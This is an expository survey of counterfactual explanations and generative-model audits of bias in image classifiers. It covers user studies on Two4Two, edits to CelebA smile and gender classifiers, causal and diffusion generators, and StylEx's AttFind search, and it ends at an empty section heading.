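The network in this experiment could also serve as its own generator. In an invertible network, the program can undo every layer exactly, so it can turn an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and recover the image from them with $x = \varphi^{-1}(z)$. A linear classifier reads the score from the features:

$$f(x) = w^{\top} z + b.$$

To change the score, the program adds a multiple of the weight vector $w$ to the features and runs the network backwards:

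$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde x) - f(x) = \alpha\, w^{\top} w.$$

The step size $\alpha$ can be set to reach any score without trial and error. This is the shortest edit from Pawelczyk and colleagues' formula, applied to features instead of raw inputs. Because it is shortest in feature space, a viewer may not see it as the smallest change to the picture. To keep the inverted pictures realistic, the researchers also trained the network to fit the distribution of its training images.

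The same features explain how bending can flip images without a consistent effect. When an edit moves the features by $\Delta z$, the score changes by

$$w^{\top}\Delta z = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta z \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the weight vector. Changing the legs moved the features by 70.8 on average and bending moved them by 68.9, so the network registered both about equally. The average angle was 79.9° for the legs and 89.8° for bending. At exactly 90° the score would not change at all. The angles for bending had a standard deviation of 1.7°, so individual images fell on both sides of the right angle, and the score rose for some and fell for others.

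Sixt and colleagues measured what the counterfactuals changed by training a second network, on images without biases, to predict attribute values from an image. They applied it to sequences of counterfactuals spanning 99% of the range of scores. On average, leg position changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, animal colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045, all on scales about 1 unit long.

The relevant attributes changed most. Shape changed more than colour, though, even though colour had the larger and more regular effect on the score, so someone who ranked attributes by how visibly they changed would wrongly put shape above colour. Shape probably changed more because, in the training pictures, a typical Stretchy with its legs far out had round blocks but could be any colour.

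### What people concluded from the pictures

Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any data. They recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and assigned 80 to each of three conditions. Everyone watched tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, and analysed the responses of the remaining 192.

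One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by score into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The counterfactual group saw the same layout, but each row showed a single animal altered to reach five different scores. The third group saw concepts, which are patterns a program extracted from the network's internal activity, with the matching regions highlighted in example pictures. All participants then judged whether the legs, colour, background, block shape and posture were relevant to the system. The answer key listed the legs, colour and block shape as relevant.

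The researchers expected participants to do better with counterfactuals than with the plain grid. Participants answered 84.5% of questions correctly with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the grid, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.44). With concepts they answered 32.2% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Colour, shape and legs all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal did not show which of them mattered.

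The similar totals for the other two conditions conceal large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with sorted grid |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |

The differences for legs, colour and background are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers hadn't preregistered these comparisons. They also removed 18 people from the counterfactual group and only 9 from the grid group. If they removed the people who struggled most with counterfactuals, that group's results look better than they should.

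The advantage on colour makes sense. Colour was informative only for a narrow band of leg positions, so red and blue animals appear in every column of the grid. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, and most of those who did missed the colour bias. One participant ruled colour out because there were blue animals of both kinds. In a counterfactual row, the same animal changes colour as its score changes, which is much harder to overlook.

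The background errors come from the same property of the display. Of the 62 people in the counterfactual group, 29 wrote that they saw no change in the background and judged it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, which nine thought too slight to matter and 12 took as evidence that the network used the background. In total, 49 people (79.0%) answered correctly and 13 did not, so the background change accounts for nearly all of the errors. That change was only 0.045, about a tenth of the change in the animal's colour.

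Sixt and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop counterfactuals that alter only relevant attributes. That may be hard, because the drift isn't necessarily a defect of the generator. Changing the background typically moved this network's score by about 0.5, up on some images and down on others. The smallest edit that reaches a new score could well include a slight background change that helps on that particular image. The 12 participants may have seen a real effect on particular images and wrongly assumed that it was general.

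Participants may also have understood relevance differently from the answer key. They had to judge the background's relevance "for the system", and changing the background does flip 2.64% of predictions. "Irrelevant" is therefore correct only if relevance means an effect with a consistent direction, and participants could not explain which meaning they used because the question allowed only a yes or no.

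The grid's good result does not make it a safe method either. It shows which attributes correlate with a high score, and in a fairly accurate classifier these will include every attribute that correlates with the label. Round blocks would appear more often at the Stretchy end even if the network did not use shape. The 93.0% who called shape relevant were right, but they could not have established this from the grid alone. With Goyal and colleagues' bars, people looking at a sorted grid would presumably have concluded that the network used colour, which it did not.

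These results come from one synthetic dataset, one trained network and one arrangement of biases, and Sixt and colleagues point out that other biases might be easier or harder to see. The participants were lay people new to the animals, whereas an engineer with access to the network could have measured effects directly. Participants also saw 10 animals at five scores each, which is much more than one flip. The researchers argue that a method that fails on these simple pictures is unlikely to succeed on photographs whose attributes overlap in the same way. That seems reasonable, though success on the simple pictures would be weaker evidence about photographs.

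### Other evidence on what people infer

Counterfactuals did better in a study of driving scenes. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to judge whether a car can turn right, but made cars on the left affect its answer too. Volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw a counterfactual for each image. Asked afterwards what they had noticed, 65% of those shown counterfactuals mentioned the left side, while nobody in the control group did. The flaw involved a separate object in an unexpected place, which is easier to notice in an edit than a shift in colour, yet about a third of those shown counterfactuals didn't report it. The control group had no scores to sort the images by, so its task was harder than that of Sixt and colleagues' grid group.

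If people mistake incidental changes for important ones, it might help to show them what doesn't matter. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) built "alterfactuals", which change irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the image equally far from the decision boundary. Their classifier separated ankle boots from sneakers, so an alterfactual might completely change a boot's colour but leave its shaft alone. In a study of 131 people, those who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's decisions better than those who saw only counterfactuals. But the groups did not differ significantly in telling relevant features from irrelevant ones, a skill people need to find shortcuts. Participants who saw no explanation also did this well, probably because they already knew how boots differ from sneakers. The researchers also had to choose the "irrelevant" features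 using other explanation methods, because they lacked the known effects that Two4Two provides.

People may also expect a different kind of counterfactual from the one a search produces. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 students to edit handwritten digits that a network had misread, so that it would read them correctly. Even when told to make the smallest changes possible, the students made much larger changes than Wachter and colleagues' search did on the same digits, and their edited digits looked more like typical examples of the right digit. A viewer who assumes that a machine edits images as a person would might well read meaning into a slight change of background.

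*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) directly examines the inference from "this changed" to "this matters", starting with interviews about credit card limit decisions with nine people who had no training in machine learning. Seven took the features in the smallest counterfactual change to be the most important ones for the original decision, and four inferred from the direction of the change how the current value had affected the score. One still believed the changed features were the important ones after reading about a separate measure of importance. The researchers then built a chatbot that explains why an inference doesn't follow before offering a more suitable explanation. In a study of 316 people, the chatbot helped participants recognise unsupported conclusions, but that study tested two other kinds of explanation, not counterfactuals.

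Other methods of explaining image models do not clearly help people more. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people saliency maps from fair and biased face-recognition models. These maps mark the pixels that contributed most to an output. Participants favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time in one pairing, which is close to chance, and the biased model 58.1% of the time in the other.

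A counterfactual can also draw attention away from a bias by naming something else. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked 294 people to choose between job candidates, aided by recommendations that systematically favoured either men or women. Some participants also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that the other candidate would have been recommended if they had a better education. These explanations mentioned only qualifications, and gender was visible only in the photographs. Across all conditions, eight participants noticed the gender bias. But once the recommendations stopped, participants who had seen them without explanations leaned towards the favoured gender in their own choices, while those who had read the counterfactuals leaned the other way.

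## Auditing smile and gender classifiers by editing chosen attributes

Two4Two generates its animals from a list of settings, but a photograph of a face has no such list, so an auditor has to learn from examples how to change one attribute. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) did this with a GAN in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, the first version of their paper on smile classifiers. They edit "known and meaningful factors of variation" and record the effect on the classifier's output, including when there is none. They contrast this with "searching over perturbations that maximally influence the classifiers output".

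### From labelled faces to an edit direction

CelebA is a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with labels for the presence or absence of 40 attributes such as "Young", "Goatee" and "Heavy Makeup". Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on these photographs. The labels belong to photographs, but the edits take place in the GAN's latent codes, so the researchers needed an encoder $E$ to estimate the code behind each photograph. They froze the generator $G$, produced faces from random codes and trained $E$ to recover the codes:

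$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\, \lVert z - E(G(z)) \rVert^2 .$$

For each attribute, they then took the estimated codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, and trained a linear classifier on most of these codes to tell the two groups apart. A linear classifier divides the space of codes with a flat boundary. The normal vector, which is perpendicular to this boundary, points in the direction that increases the evidence for the attribute fastest. The edit direction $d_a$ is this vector scaled to length 1. Adding $d_a$ to a code gives the face more of the attribute, and subtracting it gives the face less.

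If people wearing makeup smile more often in CelebA, a direction fitted to the makeup labels will also capture some smiling. The researchers therefore balanced the data so that smiling faces were equally common with and without each attribute. They balanced the "Male" label in the same way.

The audit starts from random codes:

$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[ f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z)) \right].$$

This score sensitivity is the attribute's average effect across the faces that the GAN produces. Both faces in each pair come from the generator, so the encoder's reconstruction errors can't be mistaken for effects of the edit, although they can still skew the edit direction. The researchers also confirmed that the smile classifier behaves smoothly in this space. When they randomly sampled codes on the lines between pairs of faces classified as "smiling", the classifier also labelled 98% of the resulting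 faces "smiling".

The classifier's score changed almost linearly as a code moved along an attribute direction. The length of the step therefore affects the size of an effect but rarely its sign. Comparing effect sizes between attributes is less reliable, because a step of length 1 may change a face a lot in one direction and only a little in another.

### What moved the smile classifier

Denton and colleagues report these flip rates for one full step towards each attribute:

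| Step towards | Not smiling to smiling | Smiling to not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Facial hair moved faces out of the smiling class, while makeup and lipstick moved them into it. If the scores were spread evenly around the boundary, an edit with no consistent direction would give similar rates both ways, as the background patches did for the invented classifier. The goatee's two rates differ by a factor of nearly 14, but the evidence for a consistent direction is weaker for "Young".

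The classifier's errors on real photographs fit this pattern. It wrongly labeled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of unsmiling faces without it. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with goatees, compared with 6.7% on faces without them. So the effect probably isn't limited to generated faces, though other features that accompany makeup or goatees in the photographs could also have caused these errors.

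In the later version of the paper, sensitivity was higher among images whose original score lay between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers don't explain why, but the way scores are calculated would be enough to produce this. Such a classifier usually computes a logit and converts it to a probability $p$ with the logistic function, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. An edit that lowers the logit by 0.5 takes a score of 0.50 down to 0.38, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.92, a change about one quarter as large. The higher sensitivity therefore isn't evidence that the classifier relies more on beards when a smile is ambiguous, which could be tested by comparing changes in the logits.

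### When the edit changes something else

A large effect can mean that the classifier responds to the attribute, or that the edit changed something else the classifier responds to. Denton and colleagues checked the edited faces for changes in expression. Editing towards "High Cheekbones" visibly altered the mouth, so its effect on a smile classifier is not evidence of bias. Edits to youth, blond hair, stubble and makeup left the expression much the same, but the makeup edits sometimes changed hair length or added or removed a beard.

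This makes the table harder to interpret. If a step towards makeup also removes stubble, the rows for makeup, lipstick and facial hair may largely repeat one finding, the combined effect of correlated features that distinguish CelebA's women from its men. Balancing the "Male" label should have weakened these correlations but may not have removed them. The researchers suggest asking human raters what each direction changes, but left that for later work.

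Let $n_k$ be the normal vector for attribute $k$. Moving a code by a step $d$ changes the linear reading of that attribute by $n_k \cdot d$, so an edit meant for another attribute leaks into $k$ unless $d$ is at right angles to $n_k$. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, replaced each edit direction with one at right angles to the normals of all the other attributes on their list.

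A two-dimensional example makes the correction concrete. Let the normal for hair length be $(1, 0)$ and the normal for perceived gender be $(0.6, 0.8)$. One step along the first changes the gender reading by 0.6. Subtracting the part of the hair vector that lies along the gender vector gives

$$(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48),$$

and moving in this new direction leaves the gender reading alone. The correction had a visible effect on real codes. Shortening the hair had made faces look more masculine, and after the correction it largely stopped doing so.

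In the example, the corrected edit has to move 1.25 times as far to change the hair by the same amount. In general the factor is $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two normals, and it reaches 3.2 at $\rho = 0.95$. Longer steps give unlisted attributes more chance to change and may lead to faces the generator renders poorly, so the correction works worst for the attributes that are hardest to separate.

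### Transects checked by people

Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate every edited image and used those ratings, rather than the generator's intended settings, as the truth about what each image showed. If the generator was meant to draw a woman but observers saw a man, the image counted as one of a man.

The researchers began with StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator trained on Flickr photographs. Annotators rated 5,000 random faces, and the researchers fitted the edit directions to these ratings. Labels from an existing classifier would have been cheaper, but might have passed on that classifier's biases. The researchers then built "transects", grids of matched versions of one synthetic face with a different attribute changing along each axis. To make a transect, the program moves a random code to the point where every attribute under study is neutral, then steps away from that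 point in each direction.

The main experiment used 1,000 transects of eight images, covering two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. Five people rated each image on seven attributes and on how fake it looked. Including the 5,000 initial faces, this came to 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. After removing fake-looking and ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 images.

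Balakrishnan and colleagues re-examined a well-known result by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers of their own, and both showed the same pattern on a replica of the parliamentary portraits. The pattern disappeared on the transects, where changing the skin tone of otherwise matched faces had no consistent effect on the error rate, but women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with long hair.

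To separate the attributes, the researchers fitted a regression of errors on the annotators' ratings:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j .$$

Each $\beta_j$ estimates how the log odds of an error change when attribute $j$ changes and the other rated attributes stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects. Skin colour had a negligible effect.

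The outcome here is an error, whereas the average attribute effect is measured on a score. If dark skin pushed every face towards "male", it would raise errors on women and lower them on men, and these changes could partly cancel in the regression. The separate comparisons among women and among men are therefore better evidence that skin tone had little effect.

Hair length may explain the disagreement with the earlier study. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits have short hair, so a classifier that treats short hair as a sign of being male will make most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women. The difference in error rates on those portraits is still real, and is likely to appear when the classifier is used on similar people. But the transects suggest a different fix, training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

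The finding about skin colour is less certain than the one about hair. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, an attribute nobody had rated. A classifier that associates earrings with women would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of skin colour. Lengthening men's hair also tended to add a beard, which may be why longer hair didn't produce more errors on men.

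Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that their measurements apply to any population because they describe the algorithm itself. Their results make this doubtful, because the gap in errors between men and women was fairly steady for young and middle-aged adults but different for children and the elderly. An average over one mix of ages therefore won't apply to another.

### Generators that take attributes as inputs

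Latent directions have to be found after the generator is trained. Another remedy for entanglement is to give the generator the attribute labels during training, so that one input controls the attribute and the code carries the rest. Goyal and colleagues did this with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a code and whose decoder rebuilds the image from it. They used it to estimate the causal concept effect in two ways. In the first, the decoder draws a pair of images from the same random code, one with the attribute and one without. In the second, the encoder compresses a real image, the decoder redraws it with the attribute switched, and the researchers compare the classifier's outputs for the redrawn image and the original.

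They tried both on classifiers trained with strong spurious attributes, and compared the estimates with the plain difference in score between images that have the attribute and images that don't:

| Attribute and training bias | Reference effect | Generated pairs | Edited originals | Difference without editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars: 99% of one class, 1% of the other | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
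| Object pasted into 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Blonde hair: 99% of women, 1% of men | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

The reference effects in the first two rows are exact because the researchers controlled how the images were made. In both rows, generated pairs came close to the true effect, while edited originals recovered only half of it. The last row is for a gender classifier trained on CelebA photographs, where the true effect is unknown. Its reference value comes from StarGAN, another face editor, and the edited originals agree with it best. This agreement is only weak support for edited originals because StarGAN also edited the test photographs, so both methods could understate the effect in the same way.

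Goyal and colleagues propose two quick checks of the generator. Editing the class label should have a large effect, and on coloured digits the estimated effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of about 0.2. Editing a dummy attribute assigned at random should have almost no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably giving wrong estimates. Passing the second is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because a random dummy has no correlation with other attributes that could lead the generator to entangle them.

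### Pale skin and the "attractive" label

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, used a structural causal model to supply attributes to an image generator and followed Pearl's three-step method. An encoder infers a latent code from the photograph and its attributes, equations fitted to the data update the attributes that causally depend on the edited one, and the generator produces the counterfactual image. The researchers compare this image with the generator's reconstruction of the photograph.

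They audited a classifier trained to predict CelebA's label "Attractive", a judgement made by the people who labelled the photographs. Their measure of bias is the difference between two shares of all the images:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{not attractive} \to \text{attractive}) - P(\text{attractive} \to \text{not attractive}).$$

| Edit | Flip rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | −0.001 |
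| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |

Brightening the whole picture flipped more predictions than any other edit here, but equally often in both directions. The edit to brown hair with pale skin flipped slightly fewer, and 94% of those flips were towards "attractive". The brightness edit is a rough control, and its result makes it less likely that pale skin mattered only because it lightened the picture.

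These edits always combine pale skin with a hair colour. Subtracting the bias for the hair colour alone leaves 0.140 for black hair, 0.123 for brown and 0.093 for blond. The subtraction is only approximate because the researchers left out photographs that already had the edited attribute, so the samples differ. Still, the remainder is positive for every hair colour, and pale skin also had the largest positive influence on the prediction of any single attribute they ranked. With black or brown hair, the edit raised the score of almost every face, as systematic reliance requires. The blond result is less certain because Dash and colleagues describe most of its flips as going towards "not attractive", which contradicts the positive figure in their table.

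They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between its logits for each reconstruction and its edited version. The bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032 for black hair with pale skin and from 0.154 to 0.012 for brown hair with pale skin, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. However, the same editing method produced the images for both the penalty and the test, so the classifier may have learned to ignore this generator's version of pale skin while still responding to pale skin in real images.

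The causal model had little effect in this experiment, because skin and hair colour don't cause one another. It matters more for an attribute such as age, which also affects hair colour, but using it then requires further assumptions. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that Dash and colleagues assume a particular form for their equations and estimate them from observed data. Other equations may fit the same data equally well and imply different counterfactuals. Bjøru and colleagues suggest reporting the range of results from all the models that fit.

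They also use a measure from causal inference called the probability of sufficiency. For an attribute $a$ and a predicted class $\hat y$, it is

$$P\left(\hat y_{\,do(a=1)} = 1 \mid \hat y = 0,\; a = 0\right),$$

the probability that adding the attribute would move an image into class 1, given that the image lacks the attribute and is now in class 0. This is almost the same as Denton and colleagues' flip rate from "not smiling" to "smiling", except that their version also counts faces that already had the attribute.

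### Newer generators and attribute amplification

Recent causal generators use diffusion models. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) describes a small network that plugs into a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion without changing that model's weights. Each attribute gets its own learned "word" in the prompt, and a training penalty keeps these words distinct. With these measures, adding a beard to a woman's face no longer made her other features masculine, as it had without them.

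The new method mainly improves image quality. On CelebA, its FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of edited and real images, was 8.2, against 27.9 for a GAN and 35.7 for a hierarchical variational autoencoder. Its reconstructions were also much closer to the original photographs. But its edits did not always succeed more often. Its success score was 58.5 for age, against 65.4 for the hierarchical autoencoder, and 58.8 for baldness, against 61.1. On the benchmark's measure of how much an edit disturbs everything else, where lower is better, it scored 0.310, while the older methods scored between 0.299 and 0.305. Auditors most need edits that leave everything else unchanged, so more realistic images do not necessarily make an audit more reliable.

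*Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) described a form of entanglement that is hard to see, in which an edit exaggerates an unrelated attribute's existing value rather than switching it. For example, editing an image of a healthy man to show a woman may also make the person look healthier.

They worked with chest X-rays and traced the problem to training. Their generator tended not to make the requested changes, so they fine-tuned it until a separate predictor could recognise the requested attributes in its images. The fine-tuning targets were hard labels, 0 or 1. For example, the predictor might assign a probability of 0.65 to a patient's mild pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. When the generator changes the patient's apparent race, the fine-tuning also pushes the predicted probability of effusion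 towards 1, because the label records the disease as present.

The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The AUC for disease was 94.2% on real X-rays and 97.8% on X-rays edited to change the patient's sex. They then changed the target for every unedited attribute to the predictor's output for the original image (0.65 in the example), and the AUC fell to 94.5%.

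Amplification can distort an audit even when the classifier ignores the edited attribute. Suppose editing sex raises the disease score of every sick patient by 0.05 and lowers that of every healthy patient by 0.05. If 20% of patients are sick, the average change is −0.03, which looks like an effect of sex. Editing in both directions would expose the error. A real effect of sex should change sign when the edit is reversed, but amplification produces −0.03 in both directions if the same share of men and women are sick.

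Diffusion models can amplify attributes for another reason, which Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, identified. To make an edit stronger, users of these models commonly raise a guidance weight $\omega$, so that the model samples from

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\omega}.$$

The condition $c$ contains every attribute of the face, including those that should not change, and a high weight strengthens them all. When the researchers edited men into women, the smiles also became stronger. Someone who used this tool to test a smile classifier for gender bias might find bias even if the classifier used only the mouth.

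Their remedy splits the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight:

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x) \prod_m p(c^{(m)} \mid x)^{\omega_m}.$$

The program can then strengthen the edited attribute alone. For sex edits on chest X-rays, the unwanted change in the other attributes' AUC fell from 10.7 points to 0.6. For smile edits on faces, an earlier diffusion method raised the AUC for gender by 3.0 points, while the new one lowered it by 1.5, a smaller but still unwanted change. The formula also assumes that the groups are independent given the partly noised image, which is least plausible for strongly entangled attributes.

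### Whether gender and race can be edited at all

All these remedies assume that the attribute can be isolated. To measure the effect of gender on a classifier that recognises doctors, Goyal and colleagues write, one would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor dressed and positioned in the same way. But clothes, hair and posture are part of how people express and recognise gender, so it isn't obvious which of them should stay fixed. Critics such as the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann go further and argue that race and gender cannot be switched in a person while everything else stays the same, and that counterfactual tests of discrimination rest on a misunderstanding of how such categories work in society.

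Denton and colleagues decided not to edit the attribute "Male" because of this objection. CelebA treats gender as binary and visible in a photograph, and its celebrities show only a narrow range of gender expression. Editing "Male" would change a set of stereotyped features, and the researchers feared that publishing the results would reinforce the stereotype. They recommend editing mostly objective features instead, such as beards. Having a beard doesn't make someone a man, though the two may be strongly associated, so one can measure how a beard changes a smile score without any theory of gender. Dash and colleagues also chose not to edit "Male", arguing that inconsistent social perceptions of gender make it hard to draw an unbiased causal graph.

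An auditor can look for unequal treatment without editing gender. Denton and colleagues decline to edit it, but they still break down their classifier's errors by the "Male" label. The classifier missed 11.2% of smiles on faces labelled male and 5.0% on the others. This comparison requires only the labels, but it can't identify the cause of the difference.

Balakrishnan and colleagues did edit gender, but they defined it as what a casual observer would report on seeing the picture. Their faces are synthetic, so the label can't get a real person's identity wrong. They compare this to how people see the *Venus de Milo* as female and Michelangelo's *David* as male, although both are marble. They don't present the definition as a reply to the critics, but it answers part of the objection, because observers' reports can be measured and were fairly consistent in the study's data.

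The researchers set the gender direction at right angles to those for hair length, makeup and facial hair, so it should contain whatever else makes observers see a woman. A different list of attributes would change what the edit contains and could change its effect on the classifier. In practice, beards and makeup still differed between the men and women in their transects.

Which attributes to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the audit. An engineer repairing a smile classifier would hold makeup fixed to find which feature causes the problem. Someone asking whether the classifier favours women as they usually appear in photographs would let makeup vary with gender. The objection is therefore strong against a single number called "the effect of gender" and much weaker against the effect of lipstick. Similarly, Dash and colleagues' result concerns pale skin and can't be treated as an effect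 of race.

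## StylEx, which finds attributes by search and then averages their effects

Auditors such as Denton and colleagues choose the attributes to edit in advance. StylEx, a system developed at Google, finds attributes automatically. It searches a generator for single changes that move a classifier's score, averages each change's effect over many images, and shows the strongest changes to people, who describe what they see.

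### One knob for every feature

Earlier GAN methods usually produced a single transformation from one class to the other. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a GAN to edit any image $x$ so that a classifier's probability $f(x)$ changes by a requested amount $\delta$. The edited image $x_\delta$ must look real and satisfy $f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta$, and a second edit by $-\delta$ must restore the original.

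To train the GAN, the researchers divided the range of probabilities into equal bins. The generator receives an encoded version of the image and the number of the target bin. Its training loss penalises differences between the requested and actual probabilities, and between the original image and the one recovered by reversing an edit. Once trained, the generator edits a new image in one pass, without a search. The researchers compare it to a "tuning knob". Someone studying a smile classifier could use it to change a face from clearly serious to clearly smiling and see where the class changes.

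The result is hard to interpret because the knob changes every relevant feature at once. If the classifier responds to the mouth, beards and lipstick, turning the knob widens the mouth, thins the beard and reddens the lips. A viewer sees the score rise but can't tell how much each change contributed. The change in the mouth may also be so striking that the viewer misses the other two. *DISSECT* (2021), which presents a GAN method for finding several separate concepts, notes that progressive exaggeration finds only one pathway to a different class.

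Features that the classifier ignores can change too. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the discriminator, which compares each edited image with real images that received a similar score. If smiling people in the training photographs are more often outdoors, the generator can fool the discriminator by adding sunlight, even if sunlight has no effect on the classifier.

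### A generator trained with the classifier

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) set out to change one attribute at a time. They built StylEx on StyleGAN2, the face generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used for their transects. At each layer of StyleGAN2, a linear map turns the latent code into a list of numbers that control the features that layer draws. Together, these lists make up the "StyleSpace", and each number in them is called a style coordinate. Earlier research had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute. Denton and colleagues' edit directions instead move the whole latent code.

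A standard StyleGAN2 learns to draw convincing images, but it may leave out details that matter to a particular classifier. StylEx therefore brings the classifier $C$ into the training. An encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a code, the program attaches the classifier's output to that code, and the generator rebuilds the image as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

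The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ comes from the contest with the discriminator and keeps the images realistic. The regularisation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, which StyleGAN2 already had, encourages steps of equal length in the code to change the image by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss keeps the rebuilt image close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1 .$$

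Its three parts compare the pixels, the two images' features in a separate vision network, and the codes that the encoder assigns to them.

The classifier loss is the new part:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\left[\,C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x)\,\right].$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the classifier gives a photographed leaf a 90% probability of being sick and the rebuilt leaf only 60%, the loss is 0.31. It falls to 0 when the two outputs match. The generator therefore can't smooth away the small brown spots that led the classifier to label the leaf sick, even though they cover few pixels.

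### How AttFind chooses attributes

After training, an algorithm called AttFind searches the style coordinates. It takes a target class $y$ and a set of images that the classifier puts in some other class.

1. For every image and every coordinate, the program raises the coordinate by a fixed amount, then lowers it, and records how each edit changes the classifier's logit for the target class: $\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde x) - C_y(x)$. Here $s$ is the coordinate, $d$ the direction and $\tilde x$ the edited image.
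2. It averages these changes over the images to get $\bar\Delta[s, d]$.
3. It discards any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
4. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. It removes every image on which that edit raised the logit by more than a threshold $t$, and treats those images as explained.
6. It repeats the process with the remaining coordinates and images until it has found the desired number of attributes or has no images left.

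The average in step 2 is an average attribute effect for a coordinate that does not yet have a name. Averaging corrects the main weakness of searching single images. With the invented smile classifier, AttFind would select the beard and not the background patches, whose effects average out to about 0.

Step 5 complicates the averages for later attributes, because it changes the set of images. Suppose four serious faces respond to three edits as follows, with a threshold of 1:

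| Edit | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Average over all four | Average over photos 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider mouth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Lipstick | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Beard removed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

AttFind picks the mouth first and removes photos 1 and 2. It then picks the beard, with an average of 0.90, although lipstick's effect over all four faces is larger on average and much steadier. Removing images helps AttFind find attributes that matter to different kinds of image. But to compare the attributes, an analyst should measure each one again over the full set.

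StylEx can also explain a single image. It either ranks the attributes by their effect on that image or adds edits one at a time until the predicted class changes. For one face, the five attributes that most affected an age classifier were not the ones with the largest average effects. For one sick leaf, three edits each had a small effect, but together they changed the predicted class to "healthy".

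### Flips, user studies and replications

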